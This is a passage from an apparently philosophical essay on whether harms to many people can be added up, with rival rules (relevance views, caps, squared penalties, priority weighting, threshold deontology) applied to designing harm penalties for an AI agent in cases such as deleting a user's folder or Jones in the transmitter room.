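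Suppose Ward A contains one dying person, and Ward B contains 1,000 people who will each lose a finger. Under local relevance, the hospital should treat Ward A. Then 100 people facing paraplegia arrive in Ward A, and five people facing the loss of a limb arrive in Ward B. If the hospital starts by matching the strongest claim, the five limbs outweigh the death and the 1,000 fingers outweigh the 100 cases of paraplegia, so the hospital should switch to Ward B. This is odd because Ward A gained more people than Ward B did, and their claims are stronger. Someone who added up all the claims would treat Ward B from the start.

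Steuwer responds by giving the dying person a veto. He keeps the procedure of matching claims in turn but adds that a person with a strong claim can exclude every claim of a kind that is irrelevant to hers, if counting such claims would mean she is not saved. He argues that a rescuer owes a respectful justification to everyone she fails to save. We give a dying person such a justification if we tell her that we are preventing many people from becoming paraplegic, but we trivialise her death if we tell her that we are preventing headaches. In the hospital case, the dying person can veto the claims about lost fingers, so the hospital treats Ward A.

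The veto also handles Tomlin's two cases, but it means that adding the same claim to both sides can reverse a decision. In an example of Steuwer's, ten moderate impairments match one severe impairment, ten mild ones match one moderate one, and mild impairments are irrelevant to severe ones. Group A contains one person facing severe impairment and eleven facing mild impairment. Group B contains eleven facing moderate impairment. The rescuers should save Group A, because counting the mild impairments helps the person with the strongest claim. If one person facing severe impairment joins each group, the newcomer in Group B can veto the mild impairments, and the rescuers should save Group B instead. Steuwer accepts this reversal because the newcomer would otherwise lose out for the sake of mild impairments. Hart thinks that Steuwer's view still has a version of the problem it was meant to solve.

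The other half of Horton's dilemma concerns the combination of two choices into one. Hart's stipulations give these results when the hospital compares the same four groups in pairs:

| Choice | Whom the hospital should treat |
|---|---|
| One death, or five lost limbs | The five facing lost limbs |
| 100 cases of paraplegia, or 1,000 lost fingers | The 1,000 facing lost fingers |
| One death, or 1,000 lost fingers | The dying person |
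| 100 cases of paraplegia, or five lost limbs | The 100 facing paraplegia |

Suppose the dying person and the 100 are in one ward, and everyone else is in the other. Going by the first two rows, the hospital should treat the people who will lose limbs and fingers, since those groups won separately. Going by the last two, it should treat the ward with the dying person and the 100. Whatever the hospital decides, two groups that each won on their own will lose when combined. Hart and Steuwer conclude that every relevance view must have this feature. Hart adds that Horton's argument is therefore not a true dilemma, since one of its results is unavoidable and the other is not.

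Hart then argues that the unavoidable result is tolerable. Two groups can interact, just as footballers do in a team, so the better individual players need not make the better team. He proposes matching each claim with the closest relevant claim on the other side. When the wards merge, the hospital can match lost limbs with paraplegia instead of with death. Nothing then offsets the death, and the lost fingers remain irrelevant to it, so the hospital should treat the dying person and the 100. Hart thinks this is also easier to justify to those who lose out, because the hospital can point to people in a similar situation.

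Horton anticipated that someone would accept this result. He imagined a rescuer with one pair of buttons on her left and another on her right. If her arms are too short to reach both pairs at once, she faces two separate choices and should save the limbs and then the fingers. If they are slightly longer, she may press two buttons together and save the dying person and the 100. Hart replies that the length of her arms does not matter, because two choices count as one only if a decision in one restricts the options in the other, and with Horton's buttons it does not.

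That seems right as an account of when to treat choices together, but it is less reassuring about choices that really are independent. The rescuer at the buttons could save both the dying person and the 100. By taking each choice separately she saves neither, although Hart would favour saving them if the two combinations were compared directly. An agent that clears files in many separate steps could end up in the same position.

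### More than two options

So far, each choice has had only two options, but an agent that needs disk space can often take it from any of several people. With three options, a relevance view can make each one worse than another. Suppose the agent could free enough space by deleting the folder of one person, who would lose 60, the folders of three people, who would lose 31 each, or the folders of ten people, who would lose 16 each. With the fraction at one half, it should take 60 from the one rather than 31 from each of the three, because 60 is less than 93. It should take 31 from each of the three rather than 16 from each of the ten, because 93 is less than 160. But it should take 16 from each of the ten rather than 60 from the one, because 16 is less than half of 60 and so doesn't count against it.

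Mann (2022), in *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices*, examines cycles of this kind among rescues. In her example, we can save one life, prevent 100 serious injuries or prevent a million headaches. Voorhoeve breaks such cycles by comparing every claim with the strongest one that competes with it anywhere in the choice. The headaches then don't count because a life is at stake, so the rescuer should prevent the injuries, although she should prevent the headaches if the only choice is between injuries and headaches. Voorhoeve defends this change by arguing that it would be disrespectful to let someone die so that others can avoid headaches, but not so that they can avoid serious injury. Tomlin finds this defence convincing for rescues.

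But it does not work for the folders. Suppose a million people, not ten, would lose 16 each. If the agent had to choose between harming them and harming the three who would lose 31 each, it should harm the three. Now suppose it could also take 60 from the one person. If it ignored every loss below half of the largest, the losses of 16 would no longer count, and it should harm the million. Respect for the person who would lose 60 cannot explain this, because she loses nothing whether the agent harms the three or the million. Tomlin raises a similar objection about a hospital that can cheaply save a dying patient and then has to spend the rest of its money. If it goes on ignoring mild impairments for the sake of a patient it has already saved, it treats fewer people for no good reason.

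More fundamentally, Voorhoeve's rule, as he states it, does not apply to the choice between the folders. Under his second clause, two claims compete only if the rescuer cannot satisfy both, but the agent can spare any two of these people by deleting the folders of a group to which neither belongs. Tomlin found the same feature in health care. A hospital trust with $1 million could pay for two life-saving operations at $500,000 each or a billion headache pills at a tenth of a cent each. The trust could satisfy any two individual claims together, even though the choice looks like a contest between the dying and people with headaches. Tomlin considers settling one contest at a time, starting with the strongest claim, but he finds it unclear what respect for a dying patient then requires. If the trust denies her an operation and uses some of the money to save enough people from severe impairment,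 it is unclear whether it may spend the rest preventing harms that do not count against her death.

Mann's own solution, in *The Relevance View* (2026), is to treat relevance as a relation between pairs of options and to add a rule for choosing when the pairs form a cycle. She still considers relevance a compelling account of duties to rescue, but she argues that Aggregate Relevant Claims cannot give plausible guidance among three or more options without this change. A designer who wants a relevance rule therefore cannot simply take Voorhoeve's five clauses and supply a fraction, but has to choose among rival ways of extending them. These give different results when many people stand to lose different amounts, as they nearly always will when an agent serves many people.

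The Dutch health authorities use a simpler rule. Luptakova and Voorhoeve report that the Netherlands' Institute for Healthcare disregards any illness that causes a patient to lose less than a tenth of a year in full health for each year she has it. More serious illnesses qualify for public money on a scale that rises with severity. Under the proposal behind this policy, as Voorhoeve describes it, preventing enough moderate or large harms can take priority over saving a life. The threshold is fixed. This makes sense in a health service because somebody's life nearly always depends on the same budget, so the strongest claim varies little between decisions.

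A designer could copy this by telling an agent to ignore every loss below 1 and add up the rest. Whether a loss counts would then not depend on who else was affected, so the agent's ranking of options could not be circular, and harming one more person would never make an option rank higher. The folder's owner would be safe in both P and R. But the agent could still impose a loss of 95 on one person to spare a hundred others a loss of 1.5 each. And if every loss were below 1, it would have no reason to choose a smaller loss over a larger one.

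## The case for adding up all harms

Defenders of relevance views agree that enough cases of paralysis can outweigh one death. In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) argued that people who accept judgments of this kind will find it hard to deny that enough headaches can outweigh a death too. A sprained ankle is worse than a mild headache, but hardly anyone thinks that one sprained ankle is worse than billions of mild headaches. Norcross thought that for each greater misfortune, too, there is a lesser one that would be worse overall if enough people suffered it.

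### From one death to a trillion headaches

The argument links these judgments into a chain. Norcross did not specify the numbers, so those below are only illustrations. A full version of the chain would have more steps.

1. One death is less bad than 1,000 severe mutilations.
2. A thousand severe mutilations are less bad than a million broken ankles.
3. A million broken ankles are less bad than a billion sprained ankles.
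4. A billion sprained ankles are less bad than a trillion mild headaches.
5. So one death is less bad than a trillion mild headaches.

The last line follows if "less bad than" is transitive, meaning that if A is less bad than B, and B is less bad than C, then A is less bad than C. Norcross addressed the argument to consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes. If they accept the chain, they must also accept that we may kill an innocent person to cure enough headaches.

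In *Great harms from small benefits grow*, Norcross (1998) used risk to build a shorter chain of comparisons. He expected most people to agree that it is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since about five of them would die. If it is also better for the five million to run that risk than for each to have a headache all day, then one death is better than five million such headaches.

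In *Still Lives for Headaches*, Schönherr (2017) sets out the reasoning as four premises taken from the philosopher Dale Dorsey. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one of them.

| Premise | Who rejects it | The cost |
|---|---|---|
| A mild headache is bad | Anyone who thinks very small pains don't make an outcome worse | The chain still runs down to the smallest harm that counts |
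| Harms to different people add up | Taurek, and Voorhoeve when one claim is much weaker than another | For Taurek, a million injuries are no worse than one; for Voorhoeve, verdicts about pairs of options can form a circle |
| For every harm, enough cases of some lesser harm are worse | Dorsey | Some harm is worse than any number of slightly lesser ones |
| "Worse than" is transitive | Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels | Some choices have no best option |

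A designer who tells an agent to ignore every loss below 1 rejects the premise that small harms are bad. Parfit observed that people commonly assume such harms count for nothing, and that no number of zeroes could amount to one. But under the designer's rule, enough losses of 1 can still outweigh a death.

Dorsey set the threshold at a more serious harm. He thought that thwarting one of a person's major life projects is worse than any number of harms that do not thwart one. Schönherr replies with the case of Bob, who wants to be a trombonist. Ann can either give Bob headaches that make the trombone unbearable, so that he takes up the flute, his second choice, or give everyone headaches that fall just short of ruining their plans. If she does neither, both things happen. Ann should clearly give Bob the headaches and let him take up the flute. Schönherr argues that any other threshold would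 have the same problem, because it would have to separate two harms that are almost equally bad.

Temkin rejected transitivity using an example he developed from Rachels. He compared very long lives that differ only in the pain they contain. Life A includes two years of excruciating torture. In each later life, the pain is slightly milder but lasts twice as long, until Life Y contains only the discomfort of a hangnail. Each life seems worse than the one before, yet Temkin judged A to be worse than Y. Norcross distrusted this judgment because the hangnail in Y lasts for more than 32 million years, which nobody can imagine. Two years of torture would be the same share of that life as 2.6 minutes of an eighty-year life.

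Norcross also argued that if A is worse than Y, A must have some feature that Y lacks and that explains why A is worse. One life in the sequence will be the first without this feature. The life just before it still has the feature and should therefore be worse, but Temkin holds that each life is worse than its predecessor. A defender of Temkin could answer that the intensity of pain matters most when we compare very different lives, and its duration when we compare similar ones. Hájek and Rabinowicz, writing about a similar chain in population ethics, propose a milder solution. They argue that at some steps the later item is only "almost better" than the one before it, and that this relation is not transitive.

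A designer whose agent follows a numerical penalty can't give either answer, because the penalty gives every option a number and the ordering of numbers is transitive. An agent that ranked its options in a circle would have no best choice, since each option would be worse than another. Norcross illustrates this with a driver who can send a runaway trolley towards one person who will die, a million people who will break their legs or ten billion who will get headaches. If the driver does nothing, the trolley's three cars will separate and cause all three harms.

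A person could also accept the whole chain but deny that we should always prevent the worse outcome, as Parfit suggested in his reply to Taurek. This is the most promising way out because it rejects none of the links. But we can restate the links as claims about what an agent should do. Surely an agent should take 60 from one person rather than 55 from each of a thousand, and 55 from each of the thousand rather than 50 from each of a million. Someone who agrees at every step, down to losses of 0.01, but still spares the one person in case P however many others would be delayed, has a circular set of verdicts.

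### Deaths on the road

Norcross thought most of us already accept some deaths for the sake of small benefits. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would almost certainly save many lives each year, while making travel somewhat less convenient. Yet most people don't think the country is morally obliged to impose one.

Norcross considered eight possible differences between setting a higher speed limit and killing someone to cure headaches. One is that nobody can identify the people who die because the speed limit is higher. Norcross replied with a story about two prisoners due to die by poison gas. A computer is about to spare one of them at random, but an official unplugs it and both die. Norcross argued that what the official did is as bad as killing one person, even though there is no fact about which prisoner would have lived. Another difference is that legislators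 let people die rather than kill them. Norcross answered that it would be just as hard to accept that someone may let a baby drown in order to deliver a headache cure on time.

The main reply is that road users share both the risk and the benefit. Norcross pointed out that the victims include pedestrians, children and people killed by the extra pollution. He added that killing a person to cure other people's headaches would seem no better if we first cured a headache of her own. But this overlooks that a driver can reasonably think the higher limit worth the risk before anyone knows who will die, whereas someone already chosen to be killed cannot. If we drew the victim at random from a trillion people with headaches, each of them might well accept the risk. So the reply may explain why we tolerate road deaths, but it does not show that a death is always worse than any number of headaches.

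Norcross may also have understated what each driver would lose. Someone who drives 70 miles a day at 70 miles per hour would need another 24 minutes a day at 50, or about 300 days over fifty years. That is a serious loss, and even Scanlon allows a person to add up losses within her own life. To make each driver's loss trivial, Norcross would have to ask about lowering the limit for a single day. Most people would probably not feel obliged to lower it for a day either, so his comparison still has some force, though less than it first seems to.

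### Giving priority to the worse off

An agent can add up every harm and still give extra protection to the badly off if it follows the priority view, which gives a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is. *Equality and Priority* (Parfit, 1997) adds figures to Nagel's example of a family with two children choosing between moving to the city and moving to a suburb. The children's levels of well-being would be 20 and 10 in the city, and 25 and 9 in the suburb. The suburb has the higher total, but Nagel thought the worse-off child's needs could still justify choosing the city.

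Suppose a designer divides 1,000 by each person's level of well-being and tells the agent to minimize the total of these scores. Raising someone from 10 to 20 then lowers the total by 50, while raising someone from 90 to 100 lowers it by only about 1. The total for Nagel's family is 150 in the city and 151 in the suburb, so the agent would choose the city by a narrow margin.

Suppose everyone in case P starts at 80. Deleting the folder would bring its owner down to 20 and raise the total by 37.5. Slowing the service for the other 10,000 would raise it by only 15.6, so the agent slows the service. It would take about 24,000 delayed users to outweigh the owner's loss, compared with 6,000 if the agent added up losses without weights. But the weights can also lower the number needed. If the owner would fall from 100 to 40 and the other users were all at 20, about 600 of them would be enough.

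The priority view differs from a preference for equality. Parfit notes in *Another Defence of the Priority View* that inequality can disappear in ways that make everyone worse off. An agent penalized for inequality could improve its score by harming its most prosperous users, but a score based on the priority view never improves just because someone has lost something.

Parfit's choice between saving one person with arthritis from blindness and saving many blind people from arthritis separates concern for the largest loss from concern for the worst off. Suppose that full health is 100, and that blindness lowers this by 40 and arthritis by 20. Without our help, the one person would fall from 80 to 40, and each of the many from 60 to 40. Under the largest-complaint rule, we should save the one person, however many others there are. With the weights above, two blind people are enough to outweigh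 that person, because everyone we fail to help ends up at 40, and saving the one would leave two people at that level instead of one.

Parfit thought we should judge how badly off people are over their whole lives. In another of his examples, many people were in agony yesterday, while one person had only minor pain. Today we can save that one person from agony or each of the others from minor pain. Whoever we don't help will have had one day of agony and one of minor pain. So without help, the one person would be no worse off than the others, although only he faces agony today. An agent following the priority view would therefore need to know what its users had already been through, as well as what each of them could lose.

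Parfit, in *Improving Scanlon’s Contractualism*, used the same distinction to reinterpret the case of Jones in the transmitter room. He agreed with Scanlon that utilitarians reach the wrong conclusion about Jones, but thought Scanlon had misidentified their mistake. Parfit thought utilitarians are right that numbers count, but wrong that it doesn't matter how benefits and burdens are distributed. He supported this with two medical cases about a young man called Jack.

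| | If we do nothing | If we give Jack the most help | If we help the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case One | Jack lives to 30, the others to 70 | Everyone lives to 70 | Jack lives to 30, the others to 75 |
| Case Two | Everyone lives to 30 | Jack lives to 70, the others to 30 | Everyone lives to 35 |

In both cases, Jack could gain 40 years and each of the others only five. Parfit found it fairly plausible to help Jack in Case One even if there were twenty or more others, because Jack would otherwise die much younger than they would. In Case Two, the others would die just as young as Jack without help. Scanlon's comparison of individual complaints still favors giving Jack his 40 years, even if a million others could each have five more. Parfit thought this conclusion clearly false, and would have given everyone the five years even if there were only six or seven others.

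Case Two is a strong objection to the largest-complaint rule, but it is less clear that the priority view can guarantee Jones's rescue. Suppose his hour of pain is a million times as bad as missing part of the match. An audience of a hundred million would then outweigh him unless each unit of his pain counted for more than a hundred times as much as a unit of a viewer's loss. Whatever finite weight we choose, a large enough audience will outweigh him, so the priority view cannot on its own support the belief that Jones must come first however many people are watching. Parfit himself thought it would be too extreme to help Jack in Case One whatever the number of others.

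### The jump at the cap

A cap breaks Norcross's chain at the point where losses cross the cap. Suppose c is 50, and the agent must take either 50.1 from one person or 49.9 from each of a million. The cap forbids only the loss of 50.1, so the agent does 49.9 million units of harm to spare one person a loss slightly greater than each of the million suffers. If we reduce every loss by 0.2, both options are within the cap, so the agent compares the totals and harms the one person.

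A defender of the largest-complaint rule would spare the one person in both versions, and can justify this by saying that he would lose more than anyone else. A defender of the cap can't give this reason, because it applies just as well to the version in which the capped agent harms him. She needs a reason why a loss of 50.1 is worse than any number of losses of 49.9, and Schönherr's argument against Dorsey suggests that no such reason exists.

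She might reply that the agent is still penalized for the sum of all harms below the cap, so it does not treat harm to a million people as acceptable. If another permitted option harmed fewer people by similar amounts, the agent would choose it. If it could stop, the penalty for 49.9 million units of harm would outweigh the reward for almost any task. But in a forced choice between these two options, the cap rules one out before the agent compares totals.

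### A penalty that rises with each person's loss

The designer could avoid the jump by replacing the cap with a penalty that rises steeply as the harm to one person grows. For example, the agent could square or cube each person's harm before adding up the results.

| Choice | Sum of harms | Sum of squares | Sum of cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: 60 to one person, or 0.01 to each of 10,000 | Harms the one | Spares the one | Spares the one |
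| Q: 60 to one person, or 40 to each of three | Harms the one | Harms the one | Spares the one |
| R: 45 to one person, or 0.01 to each of 10,000 | Harms the one | Spares the one | Spares the one |
| 50.1 to one person, or 49.9 to each of a million | Harms the one | Harms the one | Harms the one |

Squaring gives the same verdicts as the relevance rule here, and in S the agent would also choose 60 over 70. Squaring avoids the circular rankings of relevance views. It also ensures that an extra harm can never make an option look better, as it could under a relevance view in one of Tomlin's cases. In P, it would take more than 36 million delayed users to outweigh the harm to the folder's owner, so he is well protected, though without a guarantee.

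But squaring makes a loss of 60 count 36 times as much as a loss of 10, although it is only six times as bad for the person who bears it. A designer who squares losses is making the moral judgment that harm matters more when it falls on one person than when many share it. The priority view does not support this judgment, because it gives weight to how badly off people are, not to how much they have lost. The designer must also choose how steeply the penalty rises, and the table shows that this choice decides Q.

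### The cap as a safeguard against error

Someone could also defend the cap while accepting that it marks no moral boundary. They could think that adding up all harms would be right if the agent could measure them perfectly, but still want a cap because it can't.

In P, even on the sum rule, the agent should slow the service if each delay does less than 0.006 of harm. Suppose each delay does 0.005 of harm but the agent estimates 0.01. It will calculate a total of 100 instead of 50 and delete the folder, and the owner will lose 60. Unrelated errors would mostly cancel out across ten thousand people, but a mistaken assumption about how much any delay bothers people would skew every estimate in the same direction. The agent might also have counted thousands of accounts that nobody uses. A cap of 50 protects the owner from all these mistakes as long as the agent can tell that he would lose more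 than 50. The agent could underestimate his loss by 9 and still keep the folder.

On this defence, the jump at 50 has the same explanation as the jump at a speed limit. Driving slightly above the limit is hardly more dangerous than driving slightly below it, but the law has to set the limit somewhere. This is the best case for a fixed number so far, and a utilitarian could accept it.

The protection is incomplete, however. In R, if the harm from each delay is actually 0.004 and the agent estimates 0.01, it will take 45 from one person to avoid delays that total only 40, and the cap allows this. In P, the cap will also fail to stop an agent that estimates a loss of 60 as 49. The defence is weakest in the case with a million people, where the agent's estimate of the total would have to be almost a million times too high for sparing the one person to be the better choice. In that case, a designer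 worried about errors would do better to let the agent exceed the cap, or to have it stop and ask a human if there is time. She would also have to test how accurately the agent estimates large losses to one person and small losses to many, and set the cap accordingly. She would have reason to raise it as the estimates of small losses improved.

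## Causing harm and failing to prevent it

Most of the cases philosophers use to argue about adding up harms are about whom to save. In Taurek's case, someone has a drug to give away. In Scanlon's, a rescuer finds Jones already trapped. Voorhoeve's rule is about claims to help, and Steuwer limits his defence of relevance to saving people "as opposed to harming persons". A limit on harm governs what an agent does to people, so a designer who relies on these arguments has to show that they still hold when the agent does the harm.

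### The transmitter room under an inaction baseline

Suppose an AI agent controls the transmitter that is shocking Jones. Another hour of shocks would mean a loss of 60 for him, and missing fifteen minutes of the match would mean a loss of 0.01 for each of a million viewers. The agent measures harm against inaction, which for Krakovna and colleagues has the same effect as turning the agent off. With the agent off, the broadcast and the shocks would continue. If the agent leaves Jones there, his pain therefore doesn't count as a side effect, and his h_i is 0. If it frees him, the viewers' losses do count, and they total 10,000. His relief doesn't reduce that total, because h_i is never negative.

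A summed penalty therefore discourages the rescue, even if only one person is watching. The designer could make the rescue part of the agent's task. With a reward of 60 and β set at 1, the agent would then free Jones if fewer than 6,000 people were watching, but not if more were.

A cap of 50 permits the rescue however large the audience is, because no viewer loses anything close to 50. But it does not require the rescue, and an agent that chooses the permitted option with the smallest total harm will leave Jones where he is. The largest-complaint rule, which simplifies Scanlon's reasoning about Jones, gives the same bad result, because the largest harm is 0.01 if the agent frees him and 0 if it doesn't.

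The cap matters when the agent itself would injure Jones. Suppose Jones is safe and the broadcast has failed. A safe repair will take fifteen minutes, but the agent could restore the picture at once by sending a current through the equipment Jones is working on, which would do him 60 units of harm. He would be unhurt if the agent did nothing, so his injury is a side effect in this case. An agent with a summed penalty would still injure him if the reward for restoring the broadcast were greater than 60β. An agent with a cap of 50 would not, whatever the reward. Krakovna and colleagues think constraints are too inflexible as a general remedy for side effects, and give the example of breaking eggs to make an omelette. A defender of the cap wants that inflexibility when the side effect would be a person's broken hand.

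In a third version, Jones is trapped again, but the transmitter shuts down unless the agent keeps sending it a signal. Keeping the broadcast running now requires the agent to act. If it did nothing, the shocks would stop and the viewers would miss their fifteen minutes.

| Version | If the agent does nothing | Harm counted if it puts Jones first | Harm counted if it puts the match first | Cap of 50 |
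|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones is trapped and the transmitter runs by itself | The shocks and the match continue | 10,000 | 0 | Permits either |
| Restoring the broadcast would injure Jones | Jones is unhurt and the viewers wait | 0 | 60 | Forbids injuring Jones |
| Jones is trapped and the transmitter needs a signal | The shocks and the match stop | 0 | 60 | Forbids sending the signal |

Jones and the viewers stand to lose the same amounts in all three versions. The penalties in the first and third are reversed only because one transmitter needs a signal and the other does not, and an engineer may have chosen that design for reasons unrelated to anyone's safety.

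A designer could avoid this by measuring each person's loss against the option that is best for him, instead of against inaction. Jones would then lose 60 if the agent left him there, and the largest-complaint rule would require the rescue. But a cap of 50 would also forbid the agent from leaving anyone in serious trouble if it could end that trouble, so an agent told to renumber the lines in a file would first have to look for people to rescue.

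### Doing and allowing

Whether the signal should matter depends on the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. In both cases, the agent could have prevented the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains that, for Philippa Foot, an agent does harm if it starts a harmful sequence of events or keeps one going that would otherwise have stopped. It allows harm if it removes a barrier to such a sequence or refrains from stopping it. On her account, an agent that keeps sending the signal harms Jones, while one that leaves a self-running transmitter alone only allows his pain.

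For Warren Quinn, it would also matter why the agent leaves the transmitter on. He imagined a rescuer on a train heading towards people who are drowning. She could stop the train before it hits someone tied to the track, but she lets it run on so that she can reach the others. Quinn thought that she kills the person on the track, although she does not act, because the train is serving her purpose. On this view, an agent whose task is to keep the match on air harms Jones by leaving the transmitter on, even if the transmitter needs no signal to stay on. An inaction baseline leaves this out, because the agent's purpose does not affect what would have happened if the agent had been turned off.

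The inaction baseline closely resembles a test proposed by Alan Donagan, who asked whether the harm would have occurred if the agent had abstained from intervening in the course of nature. Frances Howard-Snyder's example of Franz is a problem for such tests. Franz, an SS officer, tortures someone to death, but his colleague Hans would have done the same at the same time if Franz had stayed at home. Franz plainly kills the victim, even though the victim would have died without him. Two software agents could be in a similar position. If each would delete a user's folder if the other did not, the folder is lost under either agent's inaction baseline, so neither deletion counts as a harm and a cap restrains neither agent.

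Harm from an agent's earlier actions is also hard to classify. Suppose a woman poisoned a teapot this morning and can still warn the man who will drink from it this afternoon. The philosopher Jason Hanna thinks she must warn him even if she could save five other people from drowning instead. An agent that scheduled a folder for deletion this morning and can still cancel is in a similar position. Under the stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, the agent receives a penalty when it schedules the deletion but no further penalty for letting it run. Under the plain inaction baseline, in which the agent never acted, the folder would still exist, so the agent has a reason to cancel.

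But the plain baseline fails if the agent frees Jones and then puts him back. Jones would have been in pain if the agent had never acted, so the plain baseline doesn't count returning him to the shocks as a harm. The stepwise baseline does, because once freed, Jones would have stayed free if the agent had done nothing more.

Some philosophers deny that the distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it matters morally. James Rachels compared a man who drowns his young cousin in the bath with another who plans to do so, finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Rachels thought the second man's behaviour was no better. Quinn replied that the distinction affects how much it takes to justify an act, not how bad the act is when nothing justifies it. The police need less justification than an ordinary citizen to enter a home, but an unjustified break-in by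 the police is no better than one by a citizen.

Frances Kamm gives a case in which causing harm is clearly harder to justify than failing to prevent it. A driver is taking five people to hospital for anti-venom before poisonous snakes reach the town, and she can arrive in time only by running over someone who is blocking the road. Running him over seems wrong. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* observes that we can surely justify not throwing a rope to one person so that we can save two others.

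Quinn traced the difference to what it means for a person's body to be his own. He argued that if other people were allowed to injure someone whenever they stood to gain more than he would lose, his body would seem to belong to the community. Howard-Snyder objected that this argument doesn't show why rights against interference should take precedence over other rights. Fiona Woollard tries to supply the missing reason. She argues that a person's body belongs to him only if he is protected both from harm by others and from the demands their needs would make on it. On her view, people therefore need both constraints against doing harm and permissions to allow it.

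An AI agent has a weak claim to permission to allow harm. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing* (Woollard 2024) describes the difference between doing and allowing as central to our understanding of our own agency. But Kamm notes that reasons that depend on an agent's personal point of view might not apply to a machine without subjective experience, whereas reasons based on the victim's moral status arguably apply to people and machines alike. Jones has the same reason to object to an injury whether a person or a machine causes it. An AI agent also gives up nothing of its own by switching off a transmitter. It therefore doesn't need the freedom to allow harm that the inaction baseline gives it.

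### Harm as a means and harm as a by-product

Another distinction is between harm that is a means to a good result and harm that is a by-product of achieving it. In the best-known example, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone diverts it to a siding, where it will kill one. Most people think it is permissible to divert the trolley, but almost everyone condemns a surgeon who kills a healthy patient to save five others with his organs. Killing the patient is a means because the surgeon needs his body to save the five. Diverting the trolley would save the five workers even if the siding were empty, so the death there is a by-product.

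In a variant called Loop, the siding rejoins the main track, so a diverted trolley will still kill the five unless the one worker's body stops it. Someone who believes in a right against being used will say that we may not divert the trolley. On one version of that view, whether an act is permissible depends on whether its good result requires using a person's body, labour or talents without consent, and not on what the agent intends. A designer may find this version convenient, because she doesn't have to establish what a program intends.

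A cap ignores the distinction. If a death is above the limit, the agent may not divert the trolley in either version, because it would only be allowing the five deaths. Judith Jarvis Thomson would probably accept this result, since she came to believe that a bystander should not divert the trolley. She argued that few of us would turn it on ourselves, and that we may not impose on a stranger a sacrifice we would refuse to make. William Fitzpatrick replied that morality cannot demand such an extreme sacrifice from us, but that we still have compelling reasons to reduce the number of deaths.

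The cap also allows agents to use people in ways they shouldn't. For example, a cap of 50 would let an agent leave one user's private documents as bait for an intruder, without asking her, as long as she lost no more than 50.

Most side effects are by-products, like the deletion in P. As *Deontological Ethics* points out, a theory based on the right against being used has to rely on consequences to explain why such harms are wrong. The right would therefore leave the sum rule in place for most side effects.

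### Whom to save and whom to harm

In cases P to S, the agent harms somebody whichever option it takes. The same is true of the driver in Foot's original trolley case, who must run over either one person or five. A constraint against doing harm applies to both options, so it cannot settle which to choose. It seems reasonable, then, for the driver or the agent to compare losses as a rescuer would. But the agent faces this choice only because the operator refuses to leave the server unprotected. If the agent could postpone the update, any damage by an intruder would be harm the agent allowed rather than did, and a constraint against doing harm might require it to leave both the folder and the service alone.

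When the agent has the option of doing nothing, the arguments about rescue still support part of what a designer wants. If the viewers' losses are too small to justify leaving Jones in pain, they are surely too small to justify inflicting the same pain on him. Suikkanen (2004), in *What We Owe to Many*, concludes more generally from the case that there are "constraints for what can be done to an individual" to secure small benefits for many. But Jones was trapped by an accident, and nobody has done anything to him.

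Comparing individual complaints does not produce a general constraint against doing harm either. Suikkanen quotes Parfit's Greater Burden Principle, which permits us to impose a burden on someone if that is the only way to save another person from a much greater one. An agent following this principle could inflict a harm of 60 on Jones to save a stranger from a harm of 95, which a cap of 50 would forbid.

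Tomlin points out that a person can add up claims without limit when deciding whom to save and still accept constraints on harming. She can hold that we ought to prevent a large enough number of headaches rather than save one life, but deny that we may kill someone to prevent them.

Taurek rejected adding up losses, but he did not need that view to condemn the five for taking David's drug by force. He called them murderers because none of them had a legitimate claim to the drug, and one attacker acting alone would have been no different. Steuwer likewise treats opposition to adding up harms and constraints on harming as distinct positions, and his thesis, *One by one*, justifies the constraints separately. A designer can therefore defend a limit on harm while still accepting that harms can be added up, but objecting to adding them up is not enough to establish a limit.

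### When enough is at stake

A cap holds no matter how much other people would gain, but few defenders of constraints now think constraints are that strict. Cook (2017), in *Deontologists Can Be Moderate*, describes the popular view, also called threshold deontology, that we may violate a constraint if and only if doing so prevents sufficiently bad consequences. This view would permit one murder to prevent a million comparable murders. Some justify such exceptions by appeal to the lesser evil, the idea that harming someone can be permissible if it prevents a much greater harm.

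Suppose malware is spreading through a hospital network, and the agent can stop it only by wiping one researcher's computer, a loss to her of 60. If the agent does nothing, other people will lose 60 each. A cap of 50 forbids wiping the computer, whether that would save two people or two million from their losses. A moderate might permit it once the harm prevented was at least ten times the harm done, which would take ten people. The figure of ten is only illustrative, but unlike a cap, any such threshold depends on how much harm the agent would prevent.

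The moderate may also want to restrict which losses count toward the threshold. Lazar notes in *Limited Aggregation and Risk* that many deontologists who are no longer absolutists still think we should save one life rather than prevent any number of minor headaches. Someone who takes a similar view of harming would not let 60,000 losses of 0.01 justify wiping the researcher's computer, even though they add up to 600. She would need a test of which losses are relevant, as well as a threshold.

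If constraints give way like this, a fixed cap gives the wrong account of when an agent may harm someone, whatever the value of c. A cap low enough to forbid killing one person also forbids killing one to prevent a million deaths, and a cap high enough to permit that killing also permits it to prevent much less harm. A defender of the cap could object that a ratio of ten to one is as arbitrary as a limit of 50, but the defender has to deny that there is any exception, while the moderate only has to accept some uncertainty about where the exception begins.

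A cap may still be defensible, however, as a limit on the agent's authority. According to *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, a constraint still applies past its threshold, although a person may then permissibly infringe it. The designer can leave the decision to infringe it to people. The agent would report the malware, and the operator could order it to wipe the computer and then answer to the researcher for the loss. This defence allows that a harm of 60 may sometimes be justified, but assumes that such cases are rare and that an agent free to act on its own judgement would too often think it had found one when it hadn't, perhaps because someone had deceived it.

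This is a good reason for a cap when the agent can safely wait for an answer. The agent can always stay within the cap by doing nothing, so the cap also avoids the difficulty in S, where every option was forbidden. But if the malware spreads faster than anyone can reply, the agent will let two million people lose 60 each to spare the researcher the same loss. The designer could add an exception for such emergencies, but then whether the agent could exceed 50 would depend on how much other people stood to lose, so the cap would no longer be fixed.

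## Risk and repeated decisions

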